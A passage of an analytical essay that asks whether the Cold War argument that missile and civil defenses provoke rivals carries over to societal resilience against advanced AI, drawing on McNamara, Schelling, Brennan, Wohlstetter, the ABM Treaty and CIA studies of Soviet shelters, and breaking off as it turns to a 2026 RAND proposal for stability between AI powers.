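# Where the analogy between nuclear-era defenses and AI resilience breaks down

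## Missile defense, shelters and AI resilience, and why defenses were called provocative

A missile defense, or anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, shoots down incoming ballistic missiles. Civil defense, an older practice, protects a population in war through shelters, evacuation plans and stockpiles. In the 1960s, a number of American strategists concluded that defending cities against nuclear attack was provocative. The United States and the Soviet Union each held back from attacking because each expected ruinous retaliation. A state with well-defended cities would have less to fear from retaliation, so its rival would have more to fear from it. The provocation worry is that a state's defenses alarm its rival in this way.

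AI resilience is a society's capacity to adapt to advanced artificial intelligence: to avoid, withstand and recover from harm done with or by it. If shelters alarmed Moscow, would a country that made itself hard to hurt with AI also alarm its rivals? Some people think Cold War strategists exaggerated the danger of defenses. Others expect AI resilience to calm rivals, and still others think a few AI defenses would cause real alarm even if most would not. All of them are responding to the same argument about nuclear weapons.

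### Interceptors and shelters

A long-range ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes, coasts through space and drops its warhead on another continent about half an hour after launch. To stop the warhead, a defender has to find it by radar, compute its path and send an interceptor to meet it. In the mid-1960s the United States was developing a system to do this, called Nike-X, and in December 1966 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara had to advise President Johnson on whether to build it. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* described two interceptors. The Spartan would fly more than 400 nautical miles and destroy warheads in space with X-rays from its own nuclear explosion. The Sprint would climb to 80,000 feet in ten seconds and intercept, within about 25 miles of its launcher, any warheads that got past the Spartan.

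The system had two types of interceptor because of decoys. In space, a light decoy travels alongside a real warhead, and radar has trouble telling them apart. The atmosphere slows decoys more than warheads, so a fast interceptor can wait until the air has separated them. But a fast short-range interceptor protects only the city beside it, so the defender has to choose in advance which cities get one. About a dozen batteries of the long-range Spartan could give some cover to the whole country.

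McNamara also listed what could go wrong. Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could blind the radars. Nobody could test the system against a large attack except by simulating one on computers. An attacker could explode warheads on the ground outside the defended zone and let the wind carry fallout over the city.

A fallout shelter keeps out radioactive dust, and a blast shelter can survive a nearby explosion. Both reduce the number of people each warhead kills without affecting the attacker's missiles. McNamara grouped shelters and interceptors in one package, which he called "Damage Limiting", and his estimate for defending American cities included about $800 million on top of the existing fallout-shelter program.

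### What AI resilience covers

The definition of AI resilience comes from *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes two ways of reducing harm from AI. The first is to change the AI or restrict who gets it, for example by training a model to refuse dangerous requests or releasing it only to vetted customers. The second, adaptation, reduces the expected harm while "holding fixed which AI capabilities are created and how they diffuse". Climate policy has a similar split between measures that cut emissions and measures, such as sea walls, that prepare for the warming that happens anyway.

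Resilience, in their usage, is the capacity to adapt. A resilient society can repeatedly spot risks, work out possible responses, carry out the good ones and measure whether they worked. By this definition, a spare transformer in a warehouse is an adaptation, and resilience is the ability to see that the country needs one and get it there. In ordinary use, the word covers both.

Bernardi and colleagues begin their case for adaptation with cost. Training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper every year, so more people can build a dangerous one, and controls on developers catch fewer of them. Adaptation can then work at three points. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving up passwords. The company can hide its staff directory to make the attack harder to start, train staff and restrict access to sensitive files so that the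 emails fail, and plant false documents among the real ones so that whatever he steals is worth less. Bernardi and colleagues link the first kind of measure to deterrence by denial, an idea from military strategy that means discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to succeed rather than by threatening punishment.

Four examples give a sense of the range.

- Patched hospital software. An AI system that reads code well can help a criminal find a flaw in the programs that run a hospital's records or pumps. A hospital that installs corrections quickly leaves him less to exploit, and defenders can use AI to find the flaw before he does.
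- Pathogen monitoring. Laboratories test sewage and patient samples for unfamiliar microbes, and doctors learn of an outbreak earlier, whether it began in nature, in a laboratory accident or with somebody who had an AI system's help.
- Spare grid equipment. Large transformers take a long time to manufacture. A utility that keeps replacements can restore power after an attack without waiting for a factory. Hackers had already cut off electricity in Ukrainian cities before AI could help them.
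- Recovery drills. Engineers practice restarting a dead power grid, and hospitals practice working without their computers.

The flaw-finding tool in the first example is dual-use, here meaning that it can be used for attack as well as defense, whereas a spare transformer can't be used for attack.

### Safe weapons and safe people

The worry that defenses were provocative grew out of a puzzle about surprise attack. By the late 1950s either superpower could more or less obliterate the other, so it was unclear why it mattered who struck first. The economist Thomas Schelling answered in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that a sensible attacker would aim at the victim's weapons (Schelling, 1980). The threat of a second strike, retaliation with the weapons that survive the first attack, deters him, but a country whose weapons all sit in the open may have no second strike.

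He illustrated this with the revolver of the Old West. It let either man kill the other, but it did not ensure that both would die, so each had a reason to draw first. If both could count on living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would gain from drawing first.

Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, had argued the practical side of this point in 1958. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, he complained that Western journalists greatly overestimated how hard a Soviet surprise attack would be and vastly underestimated how hard it would be for the West to retaliate.

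Schelling concluded that measures against surprise attack aim first at "the safety of weapons rather than the safety of people". Chicago, unlike weapons, cannot be hidden, buried or kept ten miles off the ground. A defense with an even chance of saving the city from a multi-megaton bomb is discouraging, and one that forces the enemy to triple his attack may only lead him to do so. The same modest defense is much more useful around bombers and missiles, because it is enough if a good fraction of them survive. By the same logic, a weapon that can kill only civilians, and cannot destroy the other side's missiles, is "profoundly defensive" because its owner gains nothing by using it first.

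Schelling compared the arrangement to the old practice of exchanging hostages, in which rulers who distrusted each other handed over their children as a pledge of good behavior. With long-range missiles, each side holds the other's population hostage without taking anyone from home. Strategists call this mutual vulnerability, meaning that each rival can gravely hurt the other, whatever the other does first. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a 1960 essay, Schelling (2005) added that even rivals who thoroughly distrust each other share an interest in preserving this condition. Both can want to reduce the advantage of striking first, because that advantage makes war more likely even when both have it.

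If peace depends on each side holding the other's city residents hostage, then protecting them with shelters or interceptors weakens deterrence. But the theory's founding text left room for shelters. In a footnote, Schelling said that what the hostage idea implied for civil defense also depended on other dangers, such as limited war, third-party mischief and retaliation on less than a massive scale.

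### McNamara's case against a heavy defense

McNamara took that step on heavy missile defense and made it American policy. In a San Francisco speech on September 18, 1967, McNamara (1967), in *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara*, defined the two ideas behind his argument. Assured destruction is the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after a surprise attack. First-strike capability, as he used the term, is the ability to attack and eliminate the other side's retaliatory forces. He said the United States would always keep its assured destruction capability and would never let a rival gain a first-strike capability. He estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads delivered on the Soviet Union would destroy more than a third of its population and half of its industry.

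The same speech carried his objection to a large missile defense. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he said that money was not the issue. He feared a "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon", in which a heavy American defense would push the Soviets to enlarge their offensive forces until they had canceled it. He had tried the argument on the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, three months earlier, over lunch at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. The National Security Archive (2021) describes his listener as "bemused", and Kosygin did not accept the reasoning. (McNamara used the speech to announce a light defense aimed at China, which he thought Moscow would find tolerable.)

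Put in order, the argument has six steps.

1. Each side refrains from attacking because it expects the other to retaliate.
2. A first strike would destroy most of the victim's weapons, so the retaliation would be much smaller than the victim's full arsenal.
3. A city defense too weak to stop a full arsenal might still stop most of that remnant.
4. The defense is therefore worth most to its owner if the owner strikes first.
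5. The rival can do the same sum, and has to plan for it whatever the owner says about its intentions.
6. So the rival builds more weapons, or makes its existing weapons ready to fire sooner.

The argument depends most on its fifth step, and the American government's own behavior is good evidence for that step. McNamara told his San Francisco audience that security depends on assuming "a worst plausible case", and his memorandum shows how his staff did this. American officials thought the interceptors the Soviets were building around Moscow were far inferior to Nike-X, but for planning purposes McNamara's staff assumed they were just as good. The intelligence agencies disagreed about a second Soviet system, which the Americans called Tallinn. Many of its features pointed to a defense against high-flying bombers, but some analysts thought it could also stop missiles. McNamara's planners assumed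 that the Soviets would have some missile defense around their major cities by the early 1970s, so the United States bought a new submarine missile on an accelerated schedule, a new land missile with three separately aimed warheads, and devices for slipping warheads past interceptors. He wrote that the Americans were reacting to Soviet defenses just as he expected the Soviets to react to American ones.

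This is a clear instance of a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. Even without ill will, a defense meant to stop bombers can worry the rival, and can leave its builders much less secure once the rival responds.

### Two separate complaints

The sixth step contains two different harms, and people who called defenses "destabilizing" often ran them together.

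Crisis stability means that neither side would gain by striking first when war seems near. The danger of a first strike develops mainly over minutes and days. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined how fear can reinforce itself: one side might attack because it fears attack, the other knows this and grows more inclined to attack, and the first side knows that too. He asked whether calculation alone could lead two perfectly rational players into this cycle, starting from small initial probabilities of attack. A defense that makes a first strike advantageous gives each side more to fear.

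Civil defense can add to the danger in a crisis because people cannot stay in shelters indefinitely. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling lists evacuation and going underground, along with keeping bombers in the air, among the measures a country can take for a while when it expects an attack. Pilots tire and fuel runs low, and a government that is about to lose its readiness may consider striking while it still can. A rival watching a city empty out would have to guess whether the evacuation was a precaution or preparation for a strike.

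Arms-race stability means that neither rival feels pressure to build more weapons in response to what the other buys. Without it, both waste money and build larger arsenals over a period of years, and any war between them would be more destructive.

Avoiding an arms race and keeping a crisis stable can be conflicting goals, as a calculation of Schelling's shows. Suppose a country needs 100 missiles left after an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. If the country has 200 missiles, the attacker has to fire a little over 200 to push it below 100. If it has 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. Bigger arsenals on both sides therefore make a successful first strike harder and each side calmer in a crisis, but building them is an arms race. So the objection that missile defense sets off a building program is different from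 the objection that it tempts its owner to shoot first. If the rival responds by building enough weapons to restore its retaliation, the first objection is borne out and the second no longer applies. If the rival is too slow or too poor to do that, the second objection holds and the first does not.

### An illustration with 1,000 warheads

In a hypothetical example, two states, A and B, each have 1,000 nuclear warheads. A first strike by either would destroy 90 percent of the other's warheads. The prospect of 50 warheads landing on its territory would be enough to deter either state from attacking.

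With no defenses, a first strike by A would leave B with 100 warheads, all of which would reach A if B retaliated. That is twice what it takes to deter A, so A does not attack, and B does not attack for the same reason.

Now A installs 80 interceptors, each of which always destroys one warhead. If B attacks A with its full force, 920 warheads get through, and the damage is about the same as without them. If A attacks first, B has 100 warheads left. The interceptors stop 80 of them, and 20 arrive, fewer than the 50 needed to deter A.

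The interceptors stop 80 warheads whether A strikes first or is struck first, so striking first spares A 900 warheads both before and after A builds them. But the interceptors cut the number that would hit A after it struck first from an intolerable 100 to a tolerable 20, so A could now consider attacking. This is what people mean when they say that such a defense rewards striking first, and it is why a leaky defense can frighten a rival more than its poor performance against a full attack would suggest.

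B's incentive to attack has not grown in the same way. A would still have 100 warheads after a strike by B, and B has no interceptors, so all 100 would hit B. In a crisis, though, B has to weigh that against waiting and being disarmed by a state it can no longer punish. It may decide to launch on the first report of an attack, even if the report is false.

B can restore the balance by building more warheads. For 50 to get past the 80 interceptors, 130 must survive. Since one in ten survives, B needs 1,300 warheads, 300 more than it has now.

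Shelters instead raise the number of warheads that must get through to deter A. If A's shelters halve the deaths each warhead causes, 100 warheads must arrive to do the harm that 50 did before. With shelters alone, B's 100 surviving warheads are just enough, leaving it no margin. With shelters and interceptors together, B needs 180 survivors, so it must start with 1,800 warheads.

| A's defenses | B's warheads that reach A after A strikes first | Arrivals needed to deter A | Total force B needs |
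|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 | 500 |
| Shelters | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 80 interceptors | 20 | 50 | 1,300 |
| Shelters and 80 interceptors | 20 | 100 | 1,800 |

The outcome also depends on how B responds. Adding warheads is inefficient, because nine out of ten would be destroyed in their silos. If B instead hides or hardens its existing force so that 13 percent survives, up from 10, it has the 130 surviving warheads it needs without building any more, which illustrates Schelling's point about the safety of weapons.

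Decoys do as well. Suppose each of B's 100 surviving warheads flies with one decoy that A cannot distinguish from it. A's 80 interceptors then meet 200 objects and hit, on average, 40 warheads and 40 decoys, so 60 warheads arrive. Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe, physicists with long experience of weapons work, centered their case against the American system on such countermeasures in *Scientific American* in March 1968. They argued that cheap devices, with suitable tactics, could nullify the light system the government had decided on and any other then in view. If they were right, the interceptors would have saved few lives, but a cautious rival could still have felt obliged to respond to them.

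### What it costs to cancel a defense

Whether a defense sets off an arms race that the defender cannot win depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what the defender pays for the defense with what a rival must pay to cancel it. If a rival can cancel a four-dollar defense for one dollar, the defender will run out of money first and should not start the race.

McNamara worked out the ratio for two versions of Nike-X. The lighter one would have defended 25 cities at an initial cost of about $10 billion, and the heavier one 50 cities at about $19 billion. He thought both figures were too low by half or more. He then supposed that the Soviets would respond with a new missile on mobile launchers, which is hard to find and so likely to survive a first strike.

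The result depended on how many American deaths Soviet planners thought were enough to deter Washington. If they thought 22 million would do, offsetting the American defense would cost them one dollar for every four the Americans spent. At 44 million, the two sides would spend the same. At 66 million, the Soviets would spend about $1.67 for every American dollar.

The cost ratio favors the attacker only if the attacker is content to threaten relatively few deaths. When McNamara described what 400 American warheads could do, he used a third of the Soviet population. By the figures in his table, Soviet planners who wanted to threaten the same share of Americans, roughly 66 million people in 1967, would have had to spend more than the United States. His conclusion therefore depended on more than cheap offense. He added that the Soviets could afford the response and were, in his view, virtually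 certain to make it, but that certainty was a judgment about Soviet determination and did not follow from the cost figures alone.

His casualty estimates show the action and the reaction side by side.

| American program | US deaths if the Soviets strike first | US deaths if the US strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| No missile defense | 100 million | 80 million |
| 25-city defense, no Soviet response | 15 million | 15 million |
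| 50-city defense, no Soviet response | 10 million | 5 million |
| 25-city defense, Soviets respond | 90 million | 75 million |
| 50-city defense, Soviets respond | 75 million | 70 million |

McNamara told Johnson to read the right-hand column as a Soviet planner would. It shows the deaths that Soviet retaliation would cause after an American attack, which Soviet planners would use to decide how much to build. A fall from 80 million to 5 million would have looked to them like the end of their deterrent. A force of 650 mobile missiles would bring the figure back to 70 million.

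The table also weakens McNamara's case a little. He wrote that a heavy defense would not reduce damage "in any meaningful sense" once the Soviets had responded, but by his own figures the 50-city version would still have saved 25 million Americans in a Soviet first strike. One could think that worth $19 billion, or even $40 billion, his guess at the eventual ten-year cost. He cautioned that the estimates were highly sensitive to small changes in forces and in the pattern of attack, so the defense might have saved more people or fewer.

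He did not object to every defense. He was ready to recommend a limited system, at about $4 billion, that might protect American missile silos and guard against accidental launches. In Schelling's terms, a shield over silos protects weapons and makes a first strike by the other side less attractive, while a shield over Chicago protects people, even though the hardware could be much the same.

### The 1972 treaty

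Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev wrote that distinction into law when they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in Moscow on May 26, 1972. The treaty barred each country from defending its whole territory against long-range missiles but allowed it two local sites, one around the national capital and one around a field of missile silos. Each site could have up to 100 interceptors on fixed launchers, and the silo site could have two large radars and 18 smaller ones. The treaty banned interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. A 1974 protocol cut the allowance to one site each. The Soviets kept their site around Moscow. The Americans chose a missile field in North Dakota, declared that site operational in 1975 and soon gave it up.

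One hundred interceptors could not stop an attack by thousands of warheads, and the treaty's negotiators did not expect them to. They kept the number small so that each side could see that the other's cities would stay exposed. The limit on radars gave the same assurance further into the future. Interceptors can be added quickly, but large radars take years to build and are easy to spot from a satellite, so a country that wanted to break out of the treaty would be detected early.

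The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was the one Cold War agreement that wrote into law the worry that defenses were provocative, and it applied that worry to interceptors but not to civil defense. It set no limits on shelters, evacuation plans, air defenses against bombers, or offensive warheads. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers, but the United States and the Soviet Union kept fitting several warheads to each missile. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew.

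People who doubt that the worry about provocative defenses carries over to AI usually mention four differences. AI resilience is mostly civilian work, done by hospitals, utilities and software firms. It is useful in peacetime, since a hospital benefits from patched software even in an ordinary week. It protects against criminals and accidents as well as states. And AI rivals have no settled doctrine of mutual vulnerability for a defense to upset, although something like one has been proposed under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states would deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

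A difference between nuclear-era defenses and AI resilience matters here only if it breaks one of the six steps in the argument that defenses are provocative. The Soviet Union had an innocent use for its Tallinn system, which may have been meant only to defend against bombers, but American planners still had to ask what else it could do. Would a Chinese or American planner have to ask the same about the other country's hardened power grid?

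## The view that nuclear defenses were less provocative than feared

Some strategists thought that even nuclear defenses were less provocative than feared. They argued that defenses could save tens of millions of lives without making war more likely, and that the superpowers did not respond to each other's arms purchases as mechanically as McNamara claimed. The American switch to missiles with several warheads and a 1970s dispute over Soviet shelters give some evidence for this view. If the strategists were right, fear of provocation is a poor reason to hesitate over patching hospital software.

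### Brennan's case for missile defense

Donald Brennan, a mathematician at the Hudson Institute, published "The Case for Missile Defense" in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1969. *Alternatives to Assured Destruction* (Boylan, Brennan and Kahn 1972), a study for the Pentagon, quoted its main passages. Brennan started from McNamara's own figures. In certain possible wars of the mid-1970s, 120 million Americans would die if the country had no missile defense. A system costing $10 billion to $20 billion could cut that to between 10 and 40 million. Brennan reasoned that the country would then keep perhaps 90 percent of its population and recover within five to ten years, whereas without the system it would lose more than half and might not recover.

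Herman Kahn, who co-founded Hudson, had made a similar point in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. His table of possible outcomes ran from 2 million dead and one year of economic recovery to 160 million dead and 100 years of recovery. He thought a government should care a great deal where on that scale its country ended up.

McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, replied that real political leaders would regard even one hydrogen bomb on one city as a catastrophic blunder, so a defense that cut a hundred arriving bombs to ten would not change what they dared to do. Bundy meant this as an argument against missile defense, but it also counts against the worry that defenses provoke rivals. If ten bombs deter a government as well as a hundred do, a leaky defense leaves the rival's deterrent intact, and the rival has little reason to respond.

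Brennan's figures are weak in assuming that Soviet forces would be equally strong with or without an American defense. McNamara had estimated that a Soviet response would push American deaths back up to 70 million or more. To avoid such a response, Brennan (1969), in *For the ABM*, favored negotiating with Moscow and wanted both countries to build large, life-saving defenses rather than more offensive weapons.

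Brennan preferred defenses to the less expensive option of simply cutting missiles, because he thought deep cuts would require inspections that Moscow would refuse. If each side kept only enough missiles to kill, say, 20 million people, a few hidden ones would matter a great deal, and Washington would insist on checking for them. With heavy defenses in place, a rival who cheated by a few dozen missiles would gain little. Washington could therefore tolerate more uncertainty about Soviet forces, and the two sides might find it easier to reduce their missiles later.

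Jerome Wiesner, formerly Kennedy's science adviser and an opponent of missile defense, granted part of this. He wrote that missile defense might be a good buy if both sides froze their offensive forces and built only defenses. But he did not believe they could keep to the freeze, because as defenses improved, people would argue that existing offensive forces no longer guaranteed deterrence and that the country needed more. Boylan and his co-authors thought such pessimism could be self-fulfilling, since nobody had tried.

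They also claimed that there would be less advantage in striking first if both sides had defenses, but this is true only of some defenses. In the earlier example, two states have 1,000 warheads each, and the prospect of 50 arriving warheads would deter either one. If both put 80 interceptors around their cities and leave their silos undefended, either can strike first and face only 20 warheads in return, so a crisis is more dangerous than it was with no defenses. If both also defend their silos well enough for 130 warheads to survive, 50 get through and deterrence returns. Brennan wanted heavy defense of cities, but his claim about first strikes holds only if the silos are defended too.

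Brennan also objected to mutual vulnerability on moral grounds. He thought most citizens would revolt at the idea of each superpower letting the other plant nuclear mines under its major cities, although it resembled the arrangement they already lived under. The Atlas Society's *The Moral Necessity of Missile Defense* quotes his best-known line: "We should prefer live Americans to dead Russians."

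### Is hostility the real cause?

Boylan, Brennan and Kahn questioned whether weapons alarm a country that has no quarrel with their owner. Canada had not armed itself against the enormous American arsenal next door, and Britain had not raised its defense spending because France built nuclear weapons. They argued that political tension makes one country see another's weapons purchases as threatening, and that the purchases are more an effect of the rivalry than its cause.

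This argument is right about Canada, but it doesn't help much with the superpowers, who were adversaries. McNamara never claimed that a defense would alarm an ally. The examples do show that a defense is not alarming by itself.

Supporters of civil defense had a harder problem, because many of them valued it for making American threats believable. General Thomas Power, a former head of the US Strategic Air Command, denied that civil defense was provocative and said that it "adds to the credibility of our deterrent". Boylan and his co-authors reasoned that the less damage the United States would suffer in a war, the more believable its promise to fight for an attacked ally. Kahn had long argued that a country able to evacuate its cities could bargain harder in a crisis. They may well have been right, and a more believable American threat might have protected West Berlin. But a Soviet planner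 who read these arguments would learn that American shelters were meant to make the United States more willing to risk nuclear war, which is close to what the critics said Moscow would fear.

Eugene Wigner, a Nobel laureate in physics who led civil-defense research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, argued that if the Soviets evacuated their cities, American missiles could no longer do the damage McNamara counted on. He therefore wanted to protect Americans too. He evidently thought shelters were dangerous if only one side had them, and so did most of his allies.

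### Wohlstetter's attack on the arms-race theory

In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), Albert Wohlstetter argued against the action-reaction theory of the arms race, especially its claim that planners overestimate the other side's forces and so build too much. He checked 51 American forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers from the defense secretary's annual statements of the 1960s and early 1970s. The middle of the forecast range was too high only twice, and the top of the range reached the real number only nine times. Not counting launchers they had already built or started, the Soviets added about three times as many long-range land missiles as the Americans expected.

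Wohlstetter (1974) also showed that the United States had not been racing. In *Rivals, but No "Race"*, the second half of the article, he calculated that annual American spending on strategic forces, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than $19 billion in its peak years to $6.77 billion in 1974. The stockpile's total explosive power had once been two and a half times its 1972 level.

He also thought an expected threat could discourage a buildup as easily as provoke one. A government has other things to spend money on, and it may decide that matching a large threat is hopeless. McNamara himself cited the growing Soviet missile force as a reason not to build a heavy defense of American cities.

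Some of his evidence directly concerns defenses. The United States had more than 8,000 interceptor aircraft and anti-aircraft missiles in 1959, and fewer than a seventh as many by 1972. Soviet spending on strategic forces rose steadily through the same period. If American defenses had been driving the Soviet buildup, one might expect scrapping most of them to have slowed it. This evidence is suggestive at best, because these defenses could stop bombers, while the Soviets were mostly building missiles.

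Colin Gray, a strategist who shared much of Wohlstetter's outlook, agreed in *Understanding the Arms Race* (Gray, 1982) that the phrase "arms race" misleads as much as it informs. But he thought the public had some justification for using it, since each country was "almost desperately attentive" to the other's weapons programs.

Wohlstetter's 51 forecasts all concern offensive forces, so they can't show whether Americans overreacted to Soviet defenses. On that question, the record is much less favorable to him.

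### Multiple warheads as an answer to Soviet defenses

In the 1960s American engineers learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a separate target, a design called multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRV. Interceptors now faced three warheads per missile instead of one, and ten or more from some submarine missiles.

Paul Nitze, who had been deputy secretary of defense under Johnson, wrote in a comment printed with Wohlstetter's article that the United States put multiple warheads on the Poseidon submarine missile and the Minuteman III land missile partly to get past the defenses it expected the Soviets to build. As he remembered it, American analysts at one time expected the Soviets to deploy about 2,000 long-range interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By 1974 the Soviets had fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no identified short-range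 ones.

Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, and Jeremy Stone, who directed the Federation of American Scientists, used the same history against Wohlstetter. They complained that he counted the missiles Washington underestimated but left out the defenses it overestimated. Within a year after McNamara decided to plan for a Soviet missile defense, according to Halperin and Stone, almost every intelligence analyst agreed that the Tallinn system could not stop missiles, but the United States still went ahead with multiple warheads.

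Nitze argued that the American forecasts were not foolish, because the Soviets had designed an early system called Griffon to shoot at both aircraft and missiles, and had shown the tests on television. When they saw that it would fail against the American Poseidon missile, he said, they gave up on the missile role and built anti-aircraft weapons instead. On his account, the American reaction to an expected missile defense helped persuade the Soviets to abandon it, and the competition in that area stopped.

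Wohlstetter, too, acknowledged that Soviet defenses had changed American forces, but the change made the arsenal less destructive. The United States moved from bombs dropped by aircraft to missiles largely in response to Soviet air defenses. Missiles carried smaller warheads, so the area that the American arsenal could wreck shrank by nearly half between 1960 and 1972.

Multiple warheads made striking first more attractive, at least against land-based missiles. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and it takes two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying a silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker who fires everything can cover only 500 silos. With three per missile, the attacker can cover all 1,000 with 667 missiles and have 333 left over. Each missile also becomes a more tempting target. Multiple warheads were developed partly to get through a defense that the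 other side had hardly built, so critics of missile defense could reasonably count this episode in their favor.

It is harder to say how much the Soviet defenses contributed, since Nitze called them one reason among several and multiple warheads were also a cheap way to cover more targets. The weapons certainly remained after the defenses stopped being a reason for them. *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (Warnke, 2019) recounts that after the 1972 agreements the Soviets kept building a new generation of land missiles with multiple warheads, while the US Senate approved the limits on offensive forces in return for an extensive American modernization program. American strategists feared that the new Soviet missiles could threaten their own silos.

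Soviet building did not noticeably slow after the treaty kept both countries' defenses tiny. This counts against the idea that defenses were the main cause of the arms race. It counts less against the milder claim that defenses would have made things worse, because nobody knows what Moscow would have built if the United States had defended 50 cities. Designers had also begun work on the new missiles before the treaty was signed.

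Paul C. Warnke, a former Pentagon official whose grandchild wrote the 2019 article, described the United States and the Soviet Union in 1975 as "apes on a treadmill", each copying the other. He argued that the Americans put multiple warheads on their missiles because of Soviet defenses, and the Soviets then copied the warheads. He thought the United States could stop first and see whether the Soviets did the same. His account fits the history of multiple warheads fairly well, but it poorly explains the years when American spending fell and Soviet spending rose.

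### The dispute over Soviet shelters

Soviet civil defense is in some ways the better test, because shelters resemble most AI resilience more closely than interceptors do. In *Foreign Affairs* in January 1976, Nitze cited a Soviet manual's claim that evacuation and shelters would limit casualties from an American attack on Soviet cities to 3 or 4 percent of the population. T. K. Jones, a Boeing executive who had worked with Nitze on arms-control talks, argued that simple measures such as piling earth over machines would let Soviet industry recover within a few years. If these claims were right, the Soviets could start a nuclear war and survive it.

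The CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense*, published in July 1978, is a short version of a classified study and drew on several thousand hours of research. It counted more than 100,000 full-time civil-defense staff under military command and estimated that the Soviet Union had over 15,000 blast shelters. These could hold 10 to 20 million people, depending on whether each person got a square meter of floor or half of one. That was 10 to 20 percent of the residents of cities with more than 100,000 people, and well under a tenth of the whole population. About 110,000 officials had places in hardened command posts.

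The analysts then estimated what would happen if the Soviets struck first and the United States retaliated against military and economic targets.

| Time the Soviets have to prepare | Estimated Soviet casualties |
|---|---|
| A few hours or less | Well over 100 million, more than half of them deaths |
| Two or three days | Less than half as many |
| A week or more | Low tens of millions, about half of them deaths |

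Most of the improvement came from evacuation and the rest from shelters. According to Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, the Soviet evacuation plan assigned each city resident a place on a collective farm, and each farmer had a list of the people he was to receive. But the CIA found no evidence that any large city had practiced moving its people. The Soviets also had not dispersed their industry to any significant extent, and they often built new plants beside old ones.

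It is hard to see how the Soviets could have evacuated their people and still launched a surprise first strike, because no government can secretly move tens of millions of people over the two or three days shown in the table. The analysts assumed that American forces would stay at their everyday level of readiness throughout the evacuation, but they admitted that the United States might raise it, in which case more American weapons would survive the strike.

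The CIA analysts concluded that civil defense would not embolden Soviet leaders "deliberately to expose the USSR to a higher risk" of nuclear attack. Soviet planners had made shelters part of their military strategy and almost certainly believed that shelters would help the country fight and survive a nuclear war, but they could not be confident of how well the shelters would work. The CIA's conclusion deserves less weight than the shelter counts because the analysts were judging what Soviet leaders thought without access to what those leaders said in private.

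The findings did not reassure everyone. One American official who saw them beforehand predicted that both the alarmed and the unworried would find support in them. By the figures in the CIA's *Civil Defense Overview Report Summary*, duplicating just three elements of the Soviet program in the United States would have cost about $2 billion in 1976, while American federal, state and local governments together were spending about $220 million a year. In the mid-1980s, the Heritage Foundation's *The New Case for Civil Defense* still called the difference between the two countries' ability to limit damage destabilizing.

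The practical American response to Soviet civil defense was small, though. In September 1978 President Carter ordered modest improvements to the country's own civil defense, and Congress funded little of the program. Few if any American missiles seem to have been built because of Soviet shelters, whereas Soviet interceptors helped to justify putting multiple warheads on the Poseidon missile.

### The shelter or the missiles behind it

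Finland and Switzerland built far more shelter space for their size than the Soviet Union did. Swiss law has required shelters since the 1960s, and the country now has roughly one place for every resident. Finland, which bordered the Soviet Union, has places for some 4.8 million of its 5.6 million people. Neither country had nuclear weapons, and the usual histories contain little sign that Moscow treated their shelters as a threat.

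This fits the six-step argument, which applies only to a state that could strike first, and Switzerland could not. Most of the provocation therefore seems to have come from offensive forces. The comparison is imperfect because both countries were also small and neutral, so Moscow had less reason to fear them.

People who still held that defenses provoke could fairly reply that the superpowers did have missiles, and that nobody could judge their shelters separately from those missiles. Wohlstetter himself had supplied part of this reply in his 1958 essay for RAND, where he warned that if only a few bombs survived to retaliate, "a quite modest civil defense" could keep the damage within tolerable limits.

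Nitze, Jones and Wigner all considered Soviet civil defense a serious danger but wanted more civil defense at home. Each could say, and no doubt believed, that the United States had no intention of striking first, but Soviet officials said the same about their own country. In keeping with the security dilemma, people on both sides saw the threat in the other country's defenses more easily than in their own.

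The reaction to Soviet shelters therefore gives little reason to expect alarm over similar AI resilience measures, even if the analogy holds completely. The Soviet military ran civil defense, with thousands of nuclear warheads behind it and a hostile rival watching, yet the program prompted only a few alarming articles and a small budget request. A hospital that patches its software gives a rival much less to worry about.

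Soviet shelters caused little alarm partly because they would have protected few people. An AI defense that worked far better might cause more alarm, especially if its owner also had powerful weapons and a rival relied on being able to harm that owner. The Poseidon missile is a more worrying precedent, because American planners bought new warheads for it to defeat interceptors that the Soviets mostly never built.

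## The view that AI resilience calms rivals

Some researchers think AI resilience would make war between AI powers less likely. They argue that a country able to withstand AI-driven attacks and accidents has less reason to panic when a rival pulls ahead. Michael Mazarr's 2026 RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, bases a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium on this idea.

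Mazarr uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that can do thousands of things as well as people can, or dramatically better. The United States or China may fear economic and military subjugation if it thinks the other is about to build superintelligence. Great powers with such fears have sometimes started preventive wars, attacking because they expected to be weaker later. Mazarr offers his strategy as an alternative to MAIM and its threats of sabotage.

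### The four elements

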